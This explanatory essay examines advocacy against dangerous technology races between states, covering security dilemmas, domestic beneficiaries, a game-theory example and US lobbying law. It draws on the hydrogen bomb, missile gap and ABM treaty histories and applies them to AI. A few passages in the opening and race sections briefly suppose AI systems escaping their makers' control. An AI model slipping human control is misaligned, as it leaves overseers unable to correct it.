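# Policy advocacy against dangerous technology races between states

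## Technology races between states, who gains from them, and how outsiders reach policy

A technology race is a competition in which states speed up work on a dangerous technology because they fear that a rival will get it first. The United States and the Soviet Union ran such races for the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles, and many officials in Washington now talk about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in similar terms. Commercial and scientific rivalries can be just as fierce, but a technology race differs in that the technology endangers everyone, including the winner. A warhead can go off by accident, a pathogen can escape from the laboratory that bred it, and the makers of an AI system may lose control of it.

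Policy advocacy is any attempt by people outside government decision-making to change what a government does, through research, advice, campaigning, lobbying or election spending. Scientists, campaigners and philanthropists have used it against one technology race after another since the late 1940s. The difference their advocacy made, called its counterfactual influence, is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. For example, a government that signs a treaty after ten years of campaigning may have had its own reasons to sign.

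### The security dilemma

A state can enter a race without wanting anything from its rival. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. If a country builds radars and interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles, a neighbour that relies on being able to strike back has reason to doubt that its own missiles would get through, so it builds more. The first country then takes the new missiles as evidence that its original fear was justified.

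In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law paper on AI rules, cites a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis for its definition of the term. The paper also quotes the military analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks competition over AI is "much more accurately described as a security dilemma" than as an arms race. The label affects what a state does next, because racing may be the only sensible answer to a rival bent on conquest, whereas a frightened rival might respond to reassurance.

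The political scientist Charles Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, separates justified build-ups from mistaken ones by asking whether arming was the state's best way of protecting itself. If it was, the state's surroundings caused the race, and the race adds no danger of its own. If pressures inside the state pushed it into weapons that its situation did not call for, he calls the arming "suboptimal", and the race itself does damage. Advocates of restraint have to reckon with mixed historical evidence. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Grey, declared in 1914 that the arms race had made war inevitable, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. As History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts, the 1930s then seemed to prove Grey wrong, because the next war came after Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany,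 Italy and Japan.

The atomic bomb is an awkward case under Glaser's test. Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists pressed the United States to build it because they feared a German bomb. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme because his advisers expected it to take three or four years and arms production needed the men and materials. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) classes the American effort as a mistaken sprint that took 0.4 per cent of US output in 1944 and gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. It also accepts that the scientists were right to push for the bomb given what they knew in 1942, which seems fair. The mistake came from faulty intelligence, as it did again in the late 1950s, when American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

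AI may be worse in this respect. Missy Cummings, an AI researcher cited in the Bulletin article, points out that a state can fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals may then spend heavily chasing a capability nobody has. Software is also hard to count from a satellite, which makes it harder for one state to verify that another is keeping an agreement.

### Competition as a danger in itself

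Christian Ruhl and Stephen Clare's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* examines the rivalry between states that lies behind several global catastrophic risks. Most work on global catastrophe studies one hazard at a time, such as pandemics or nuclear war. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the report in January 2024. Ruhl and Clare argue that competition makes governments race for military superiority, grow paranoid about their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies. It has sped up the development of dangerous technologies in the past and in some cases led to their creation. They trace seven effects of competition on catastrophic risk and group them under war, accidents and proliferation.

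*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how a race to build AI far beyond human ability could lead to war. The race would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, and it would leave them unsure who was ahead and afraid that the balance of power was shifting.

Technology races can cause accidents by encouraging haste. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state puts a technology to use before learning how to limit its risks. If the two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds off unless it catches up. Greater hostility makes it less willing to wait, so in this model political relations affect the risk of accidents as well as the risk of war. Races can also lead to proliferation. The Soviet bomb, for example, drew on work stolen from the Manhattan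 Project.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that the assumptions that would lead the United States to race to superintelligence also make racing dangerous. An American government would race if it believed that the technology would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. A rival government with the same beliefs would see an American lead as a threat to its survival, and might act before that lead became permanent. The paper also warns that a race could lead to loss of control over the system itself and damage liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the simpler point that at most one party can win, and it may not be the United States. Both arguments assume that superintelligence would arrive suddenly and be decisive. If it came slowly, states would have time to adapt, and they would have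 less reason to race or to fear a race.

Ruhl and Clare acknowledge that the effects are hard to measure. They are unsure how large the effects are and, for some, even of the direction. Fear of theft, for instance, might reduce some risks by leading a state to guard its dangerous knowledge more closely. The organisation's earlier *Great power conflict report* put the chance of a major war in the next hundred years at about one in three. That figure averages three models, weighted by the author's confidence in each, so it reflects judgment more than measurement.

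Ruhl and Clare found little philanthropic money aimed at the problem, and they sketch some options for donors: non-proliferation measures, better threat assessment, a stronger safety culture inside government, and policy advocacy. Their main doubt is whether such efforts would change anything. States have strong reasons to compete, and people within those states have their own reasons to encourage competition. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, judged governments ineffectual at regulating either lethal autonomous weapons or synthetic biology.

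### Who gains inside the state

Domestic beneficiaries are the people and organisations inside a state that gain money, budget, status or votes when it competes. Dwight Eisenhower, who had spent most of his career as a soldier, gave the best-known warning about them in a televised address on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office as president. He said that the United States had no armaments industry until the Second World War but now had a permanent one, with three and a half million people in the defence establishment and military spending above the net income of all American corporations. He asked Americans to guard against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", by the "military-industrial complex".

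Eisenhower's warning covered "unsought" influence too. A town that depends on an aircraft plant sways its congressman without anyone planning to. The full text in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)* shows that he also accepted that the country needed the arms industry. His second warning, less often remembered, was that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". He was talking about federally funded research, but the phrase also fits scientists who advise against weapons. The Teaching American History edition of the *Farewell Address (1961)* includes the criticism that his own administration's nuclear policy had nurtured the complex he deplored.

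The groups that gain differ in what they want and in what they can do about it.

| Beneficiary | What it gains from competition | Its tools |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services | Budgets, missions, new commands | Secret estimates of the enemy; testimony to Congress |
| Weapons laboratories | Funding, scientific standing | Technical authority that few outsiders can challenge |
| Contractors | Sales | Lobbying, campaign gifts, subcontracts spread over many districts |
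| Legislators with local plants or bases | Jobs for their voters | Votes on budgets and treaties; committee posts |
| Technology firms | Contracts, lighter regulation | Expertise that officials lack; lobbying and, lately, election spending on AI |
| Politicians who gain by looking tough | Votes, attention | Speeches; accusing opponents of weakness |

The groups that gain from a race can all use threat inflation, which means presenting a rival's capability or intention as greater than the evidence supports. They can do this without lying, since an air force that plans for the worst will read an ambiguous photograph in the worst way. Technology firms can argue that rules at home hand victory to a foreign competitor. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls giving up rules for the sake of winning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it, arguing that a state needs rules to manage the risks of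 the technology it hopes to profit from. The rival state has beneficiaries too. China pursues a strategy of "military-civil fusion", which Project Ploughshares' *On geopolitics and innovation* describes as built around technologies with both military and civilian uses. This strategy presumably gives Chinese firms and officers a shared interest in competing.

In 1996, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that it was "dangerously inadequate" to explain nuclear weapons by national security alone. He added two other models, which South Asian Voices summarises. In the norms model, building or refusing a bomb symbolises a state's modernity and identity. In the domestic politics model, weapons serve the interests of politicians and bureaucracies at home. In this model, scientists in state laboratories and officers in particular services do not wait for a leader to feel threatened. They encourage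 alarming views of the enemy, back sympathetic politicians and lobby for funding, which helps create demand for the weapons they supply.

Farago (2025) defends the security model after comparing several countries' nuclear programmes. He finds that domestic politics and norms play a large part, but that underlying fears about security shape both. If he is right, advocates who weaken a contractor's lobby without reducing those fears will achieve little. The historian Lawrence Freedman, writing in the Bennett School of Public Policy's anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), describes states locked into competition as much by domestic pressures as by real geopolitical need. The evidence does not settle how much each cause contributes, and the balance surely varies from case to case. The two causes also affect each other.

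### A worked example

A leader must decide whether to build a weapon without knowing what the rival will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to the leader's state, with numbers invented for illustration.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Leader restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Leader builds | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call a race an assurance game when each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. Suppose mutual restraint, the best outcome, is worth 4 to each side, and restraining while the rival builds, the worst, is worth 0. Building is worth 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if the rival also builds. If a leader thinks the rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as building when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least two thirds. A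 leader who is 60 per cent sure that the rival will restrain therefore builds, and if the rival reasons the same way, both get 2 instead of 4.

Now suppose that building also brings domestic beneficiaries a gain of 2, which the leader counts with weight *w*. A weight of 0 means that the leader ignores them, and a weight of 1 that their gain counts as fully as the nation's. Building is now worth 2 + *p* + 2*w*, and restraint is the better choice only if

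*p* ≥ (2 + 2*w*) / 3.

The required belief is 0.67 at *w* = 0, 0.83 at *w* = 0.25, and 1 at *w* = 0.5, where the leader would have to be certain. Above *w* = 0.5, no belief is enough, because the leader prefers building alone to mutual restraint. The assurance game has then become a prisoner's dilemma, though the rival has done nothing to cause the change.

Advocacy can change three things in this calculation: the payoffs, the belief about the rival, and the weight of the beneficiaries.

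Some arguments about payoffs are more useful than others. A leader with *w* = 0.25 needs a belief of 0.83. If she concludes from research that a mutual race is worth only 1 instead of 2, the requirement falls to 0.75. If she concludes that building alone is more dangerous than she thought, and so worth 2 instead of 3, it falls to about 0.63. The warning about building alone is also more effective under domestic pressure. At *w* = 0.5, it lowers the requirement to 0.75, while the warning about a mutual race leaves it at 1. Katzke and Futerman in effect give the warning about building alone when they say that even the winner of a race to superintelligence might lose control of it.

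Rewarding restraint is another way to change the payoffs. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, since each side loses by breaking it. But when the prize for coming first is large, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

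Threat inflation makes leaders less confident that a rival will hold back. A leader with *w* = 0.25 will hold back if she puts the probability of the rival's restraint at 0.9, but she will build if an alarming briefing lowers her estimate to 0.8. Better intelligence, verification and contact with the other side can raise that estimate, but they do not always reduce tension. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled what states know about each other's abilities and found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A state may give up the race if it learns it is far behind, but may hurry if it learns it is level.

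Advocates can also do harm. If the true chance of the rival's restraint is 0.2, restraint is worth 0.8 to the state and building is worth 2.2, so a campaigner who persuades the leader to trust the rival makes the country less safe. The *Great power conflict report* refers to this kind of harm when it warns that projects in this field often carry large downside risks.

A leader gives the beneficiaries less weight when she finds votes, money or respectable allies on the side of restraint. Advocates can also win over opponents of restraint with a side payment, which is money or a programme given to them in return for accepting it. If the weapons laboratories in the example received a research programme worth 1 in exchange for a ban, their net gain from building would fall from 2 to 1, and a leader with *w* = 0.5 would need a belief of 0.83 instead of certainty. However, the programme may keep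 the laboratories ready for the next race.

The example simplifies by treating the choice as a single decision, when real programmes run for decades, and by assuming that the rival's thinking stays fixed. In practice the rival is making the same calculation and wondering about the leader's own contractors and generals, so a strong arms lobby in one state lowers *p* in the other.

### The channels

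The most direct way to influence a decision is to advise officials from the inside. A scientist with a security clearance sits on an advisory committee, sees the secret estimates and can tell a president that a weapon will not work or that a ban is safe. In return, the scientist must stay silent in public, and officials can stop inviting an adviser they find tiresome. Donors can also pay for technical specialists to spend a year or two in congressional offices or federal agencies, which often have nobody who understands the technology. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs such placements, and Founders Pledge's *Research database* lists it as an active recommendation to donors. The specialists work for the office, not the donor, so donors are funding expertise with no promise about how anyone will vote.

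Research reaches legislators through reports, private briefings and testimony. In June 2025 Beall (2025) told the House committee on competition with China that the United States was in two AI races, and that only the race for commercial dominance was well understood. Such testimony can change how members divide up a problem, even if no bill follows. Much of the research behind such hearings depends on donors. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) came out of a programme funded partly by gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, the investor Jaan Tallinn and others. RAND describes the programme as independently initiated, but opponents of restraint are likely to bring up the funding.

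Public campaigns mostly counter the influence of those who gain from a race by giving politicians a reason to fear voters who oppose it. Some try to change beliefs instead. The essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy anthology criticize the phrase "AI arms race", arguing that it can be self-fulfilling because leaders who accept it stop considering alternatives.

Track 2 dialogue means unofficial talks between experts of rival states, who can pass what they hear to their governments. It influences beliefs in both capitals at once, and it can continue after diplomats have stopped speaking. It is also cheap, as programmes involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy, according to Founders Pledge, one of the larger funders. In a direct demonstration, advocates do something that officials have called impossible, for instance by setting up instruments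 to show that outsiders could detect a breach of a proposed treaty. Direct demonstrations are rarer than the other methods because they require technical skill and often a foreign government's permission.

The remaining channels are lobbying and election money, where the beneficiaries have the most practice. Lobbyists ask for a particular decision, such as a vote, a budget line, or an export control (a legal limit on selling a technology to another country). Election money helps choose who makes the decisions. All these channels depend on timing. A policy window is a short period in which a government is ready to change course on an issue, perhaps after an accident or a change of president. Advocates who have a detailed proposal ready when the window opens have a large advantage over those who start writing then.

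### What US law allows

American law limits most of these channels to particular kinds of organisation. Private foundations, which wealthy families and companies usually use for their giving, face the tightest limits. A foundation owes a 20 per cent penalty tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and 100 per cent if it fails to correct the violation, so in practice foundations do not lobby. They also may not take sides in elections for public office.

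Tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence legislation. A foundation may publish non-partisan analysis that reaches a conclusion about a bill if it sets out the facts fully and does not urge readers to contact their representatives. It may also give technical advice to a committee that asks for it in writing, and make general grants to charities that lobby if it does not earmark the money for lobbying. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once negotiations begin, but an order that the president can give alone does not. A foundation can therefore pay for a campaign asking the president to renounce a weapon by order, but not for one asking senators to approve a treaty banning it.

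A public charity, which draws its income from many sources, may lobby within limits. Most that lobby seriously choose to have their lobbying budget limited by a fixed scale, which starts at 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their annual spending and is capped at $1 million. They may spend no more than a quarter of that limit on appeals to the general public. Charities must also stay out of elections.

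An advocacy group that the tax code classes as a social welfare organisation can lobby without limit, and it can spend on elections as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and the public usually does not learn their names. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, and it must disclose its donors. Foundations and charities may not contribute to a super PAC, but a philanthropist may do so with personal money, which is why the same donor can fund a research institute and, separately, back a congressional candidate.

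The rules on political spending treat the two sides of a debate about weapons unequally. A company with federal contracts may not donate to a super PAC in federal races, but its executives may. The company can also spend unlimited amounts lobbying Congress for a new missile, although it can't deduct that spending from its taxable income.

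## The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap, 1949 to 1961

On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic bomb, about three years sooner than the US government had expected. Within two weeks a few officials and physicists were pressing him to build the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the Super. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Its advocates expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, though nobody yet knew how to make one.

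### The advisers' report

The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear weapons programme. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, wrote to the others proposing an effort to build a hydrogen bomb, comparable to the wartime atomic bomb project. At his request, the commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington on the last weekend of October, and none endorsed a high-priority programme.

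The General Advisory Committee (1949) objected to the Super mainly because it had no natural size limit and using it would mean killing civilians in vast numbers. Once engineers had solved ignition, they could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The committee gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. It did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use in battle.

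Six members, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super for good. They hoped that American restraint would set an example, and thought the United States could retaliate against a Soviet Super with its existing atomic bombs. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but made renunciation conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. A country would have to test the weapon to be sure it worked, and they argued that the United States could probably detect such a test even without inspectors.

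The commission then split three to two, as its chairman, Lilienthal (1949), reported to Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. He and two colleagues advised against building the Super for the time being. One of them, Henry Smyth, pointed out that a president could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted first to approach Moscow in secret about arms control, and to build the bomb if that failed.

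### The campaign for the Super

By mid-October the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were lobbying the Pentagon. Their main ally in Congress was Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the joint committee on atomic energy. Strauss worked through an old friend on Truman's staff.

McMahon sent Truman a long letter answering the advisers point by point. He noticed that they called the Super uniquely terrible yet said ordinary atomic bombs could do the same military job, which was a real weakness in their case. He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He dismissed the Fermi-Rabi proposal as a "mere paper pledge" and doubted that distant instruments could identify a thermonuclear explosion. He wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

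By late November, Strauss no longer advised an approach to Moscow. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) urged developing the hydrogen bomb at the highest priority and doubted that "a government of atheists" would give it up on moral grounds. He also quoted a 1945 report in which some of the advisers who now opposed the bomb had recommended research on it. This was a fair criticism. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, trace how Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence all changed their positions on the bomb, then known as the Super, between the war and 1949.

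The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop others from building it.

Truman had asked Lilienthal, the defence secretary and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him together, but they met only twice before settling their recommendation, and the Joint Chiefs had already persuaded Truman by 19 January. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described how the decision ended in The New York Review of Books in 1982. When the three men brought Truman their recommendation on 31 January 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The meeting took seven minutes. The public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) only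 directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* judges that he had little doubt about the outcome, which seems right. Strauss and Teller probably brought the decision forward by some months and narrowed the choices that reached Truman. Even without them, the outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 would very likely have led him to give the same order.

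### Why the advisers lost

Truman wanted even the existence of the question kept secret, so the advisers gave no speeches and recruited no senators. Meanwhile McMahon hinted to the White House that Congress might react badly if he did not get a crash programme. Rabi later regretted that the advisers had left the lobbying to the other side. Secrecy also kept officials ignorant. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, was supposed to advise on the Super without knowing how many atomic bombs his country already had.

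More openness might not have helped the advisers, however. McMahon himself wanted Truman to take the matter to the public and the United Nations, presumably because he expected to win. Communists had just taken power in China, the Berlin blockade was recent, and Truman had more critics on his right than on his left.

The advisers had a deeper problem, which was that most of them could not answer Truman's question. Acheson spoke to Oppenheimer and Conant and shared some of their dread, but he still could not see why Stalin would follow an American example. In terms of the worked example above, he put the chance of Soviet restraint near zero, and they gave him no reason to raise it. Fermi and Rabi had the start of an answer, because a detectable test would have given warning of a broken pledge. Bundy found no record that anyone asked them to develop this idea. Lilienthal won one concession,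 a broad review of military and diplomatic policy, which he had hoped would delay the bomb. The review produced NSC-68, which argued for a vast American military build-up.

Oppenheimer's advice was held against him four years later. William Borden, who had helped McMahon with his letter, came to believe that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and in 1954 a government board held hearings on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces an exchange in which a lawyer read Oppenheimer's secret advice back to him. Oppenheimer had suggested that his opposition was neither permanent nor unqualified, but then had to admit that he had signed a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". The board's chairman, Gordon Gray, said that an adviser on such matters must genuinely believe in having the strongest possible offensive forces.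 Bundy observed that President Eisenhower would also have failed to meet that standard.

Oppenheimer lost his clearance, which ended his career as an adviser. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) adds that the government had put scientists who favoured arms control under heavy surveillance after Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, confessed in 1950 to spying. Teller, by contrast, got a second national weapons laboratory. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the late 1960s took their case to the public and the Senate, and were much more successful than Oppenheimer.

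### Whether restraint was a missed opportunity

The physicist Herbert York worked on the hydrogen bomb and became the first director of Teller's new laboratory, but he concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 was much smaller, and it did not test a true Super until 1955. York calculated that the United States could have done nothing until the 1953 test and still kept pace, protected in the meantime by a far larger stock of atomic bombs. If so, the campaigners were right that Soviet scientists could build the weapon but exaggerated the danger of delay, because coming second would not have been fatal.

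Bundy accepted York's technical argument but not its politics, because a president who held back and then watched the Soviet Union test first would have suffered badly at home. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two courses put to him. But he believed the United States missed a chance to offer Moscow a ban on thermonuclear tests, which would have needed no inspectors and would have left scientists free to continue theoretical work. The offer had to come before the first test, because afterwards one country would have the weapon. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, saw this in 1952 and argued privately for trying to stop the weapon. He took his case as high as Acheson, who thought the programme had too much momentum to stop.

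Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before becoming a dissident, believed that Soviet leaders would have exploited an American decision to renounce the weapon. In a passage quoted by EncycloSearch, an online encyclopedia, he wrote that they would have seen it "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity". The dates support him. *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, records that the Soviet government set Sakharov's group to work on the problem in June 1948, well before Truman's decision. The formal Soviet order to build a device came in February 1950, a few weeks after Truman's announcement, so the announcement may have added urgency to an existing programme.

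Sakharov's judgement is close to decisive against Oppenheimer and Conant, who relied on the power of example. It has less bearing on Fermi and Rabi's proposal, because he was describing the United States giving up the weapon alone. Under a mutual pledge, the United States could have resumed work once it detected a Soviet test. McMahon wrongly doubted that such a test could be detected; American scientists identified the 1953 explosion as thermonuclear from its debris. Stalin would probably still have refused the pledge, or signed it and continued the work in the laboratory. But if York was right about how quickly the United States could recover, making the offer would have done it little harm.

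### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A month later the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts advising Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, which did most of its work for the Air Force. He later recalled that in 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s.

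These forecasts rested mostly on what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow ordered a crash programme. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so a failure to find missiles proved little. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made matters worse by boasting that he was turning missiles out "like sausages". The threat was easy to exaggerate because the evidence allowed a wide range of estimates, and the recognised experts included Air Force intelligence officers, who tended to argue for the highest figures. Their service had the most to gain from those figures, in bombers and missiles of its own.

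In 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, took even higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers to Eisenhower. They came from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the missile gap, first in the Senate and then in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but for most of this period he could not produce his best evidence without admitting to the spy flights. Secrecy thus made the exaggerated estimates hard to correct, just as it had kept opponents of the Super from arguing their case in public in 1949.

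Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles. In June, American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for them. The National Intelligence Estimate of 21 September, since declassified, lowered the range to 10 to 25, though the Air Force dissented in favour of a higher figure. Many later accounts say that the agencies cut the number to four, but that number comes from Ellsberg's memoir, which describes four missiles at a single site, Plesetsk. Four may well be nearer the truth, because the Soviet Union built only a handful of launch pads for its first intercontinental missile. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles, more than either figure.

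The correction changed less than one might expect. Kennedy had already asked Congress for more missiles in March 1961, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. Eisenhower had given long-range missiles top priority in 1955, before the scare began. The scare made the American programme bigger and more hurried, and made later cuts politically harder.

### Experts and imagined races

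Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, compares Ellsberg with Szilard, who had pressed for the atomic bomb. Both feared nuclear weapons but helped build up American nuclear strength because they thought a tyranny was ahead. Belfield warns that well-meaning experts can start or feed a race that their rival has not joined. He estimates that such advocacy brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and the build-up of long-range missiles by around five years.

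Those estimates look high. The letter that Szilard and Einstein sent President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 led at first to a small committee, and Roosevelt approved a serious effort only in October 1941, after British scientists had reported that a bomb was feasible. The American missile programme was well under way before the Gaither committee met. Belfield also accepts that two striking cases do not establish a general pattern. The Soviet Union really was working on a hydrogen bomb, and American intelligence had expected the first Soviet atomic test to come later than 1949. He also gives a Soviet example, the germ-weapons programme of the 1970s, whose leaders wrongly believed that the United States was hiding one of its own.

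His advice to find out whether a race exists before urging a government to run it, and to be wary when the evidence is secret, still seems sound. He has AI in mind, and worries that researchers who fear the technology might one day campaign for an American crash programme because they believe that China has one. Ellsberg's account of RAND shows how hard the advice can be to follow. Ellsberg and a colleague declined the institute's generous pension because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it. Army and Navy intelligence had argued since about 1959 that the Soviet Union had only a few missiles, but hardly anyone at RAND, whose main client was the Air Force, took them seriously.

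## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the scientists behind it

Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer, directed the staff of the Gaither committee, whose warnings in 1957 fed the fear of a missile gap. But Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) quotes him recalling that the work convinced him the United States could not protect its people in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match its efforts. In the 1960s he became a leading opponent of anti-ballistic missiles, interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each only a token defence. Scientists had been arguing for such limits across the Cold War divide since 1964, and supporters of Track 2 dialogue often cite the treaty as its greatest success.

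### Warheads against interceptors

Suppose country A has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and expects half of them to survive a surprise attack by country B. Its leaders think that 50 warheads landing on B are just enough to deter an attack. B then builds 40 interceptors. If each one stops a warhead, only 10 of A's 50 surviving warheads get through. To get 50 through again, A needs 90 missiles to survive, so it has to build 80 more, for a total of 180.

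B may even end up worse off than if it had built no interceptors. A cannot test B's interceptors, so it plans as if they work perfectly. If only half of them work, they stop 20 of the 90 warheads and 70 land on B, compared with 50 before it built them.

The interceptors also make a crisis more dangerous until A has responded to them. B can expect 10 warheads in return if it strikes first, but 60 if it waits for A to strike. A frightened leader might think 10 survivable. A's leaders can make the same calculation, which gives them a reason to fire early.

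All this depends on cost. If interceptors were much cheaper than warheads, B could keep adding them until A gave up. In the 1960s warheads were cheaper, and they became cheaper still when engineers learned to put several on one missile. If A had three warheads on each of its 100 missiles, 150 would survive, and at least 110 of those would get past B's interceptors. American planners reasoned in a similar way. A 1969 Pentagon paper, *Discussion of U.S. Intelligence Needs on Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)*, called Soviet defences a "primary influence" on the size and nature of American offensive forces.

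### How the argument reached Moscow

American strategists developed this argument around 1960. Wiesner, the economist Thomas Schelling and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, belonged to a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control (Evangelista, 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). Adler calls such people an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want the same policy. He adds that this one was really several factions with common opponents.

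They met Soviet scientists through the Pugwash conferences. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Einstein and others, that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, say attendance was by invitation only and the organisers sought out Western scientists with government contacts. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about security.

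The conferences soon grew too large for detailed work. At the 1960 Moscow conference, participants proposed a smaller US-Soviet study group. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 to 1975. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and senior figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

The American argument failed at first. In 1964 Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, urged Soviet scientists to support a ban on missile defences. Millionshchikov later admitted that his side had not thought the proposal worth analysing. He said Soviet citizens remembered the destruction of the Second World War too vividly to accept a ban on defending themselves.

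Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, reacted in much the same way in 1967. In February the British prime minister and foreign secretary asked him to consider a halt to ABM development. He called the preference for cheaper offensive weapons "obscurantism and misanthropy", according to an American official's notes on the British record in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). In June he met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, where the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case again over lunch. That afternoon Kosygin told Johnson he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had compared the costs of offence and defence, according to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*.

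The usual story exaggerates how far Soviet leaders had to move between 1967 and 1972. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes them as baffled, and supposes that they were hearing in detail for the first time how offence and defence are related. A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) likewise calls Kosygin "bemused". The London notes make this hard to believe. Four months before Glassboro, Kosygin told the British that he fully understood how defences stimulate new offensive weapons, and that he did not want to build ABMs because they were very costly. He objected that a ban on defences alone would free money for offensive missiles. At Glassboro he said he would agree with McNamara if the talks covered both offensive and defensive weapons.

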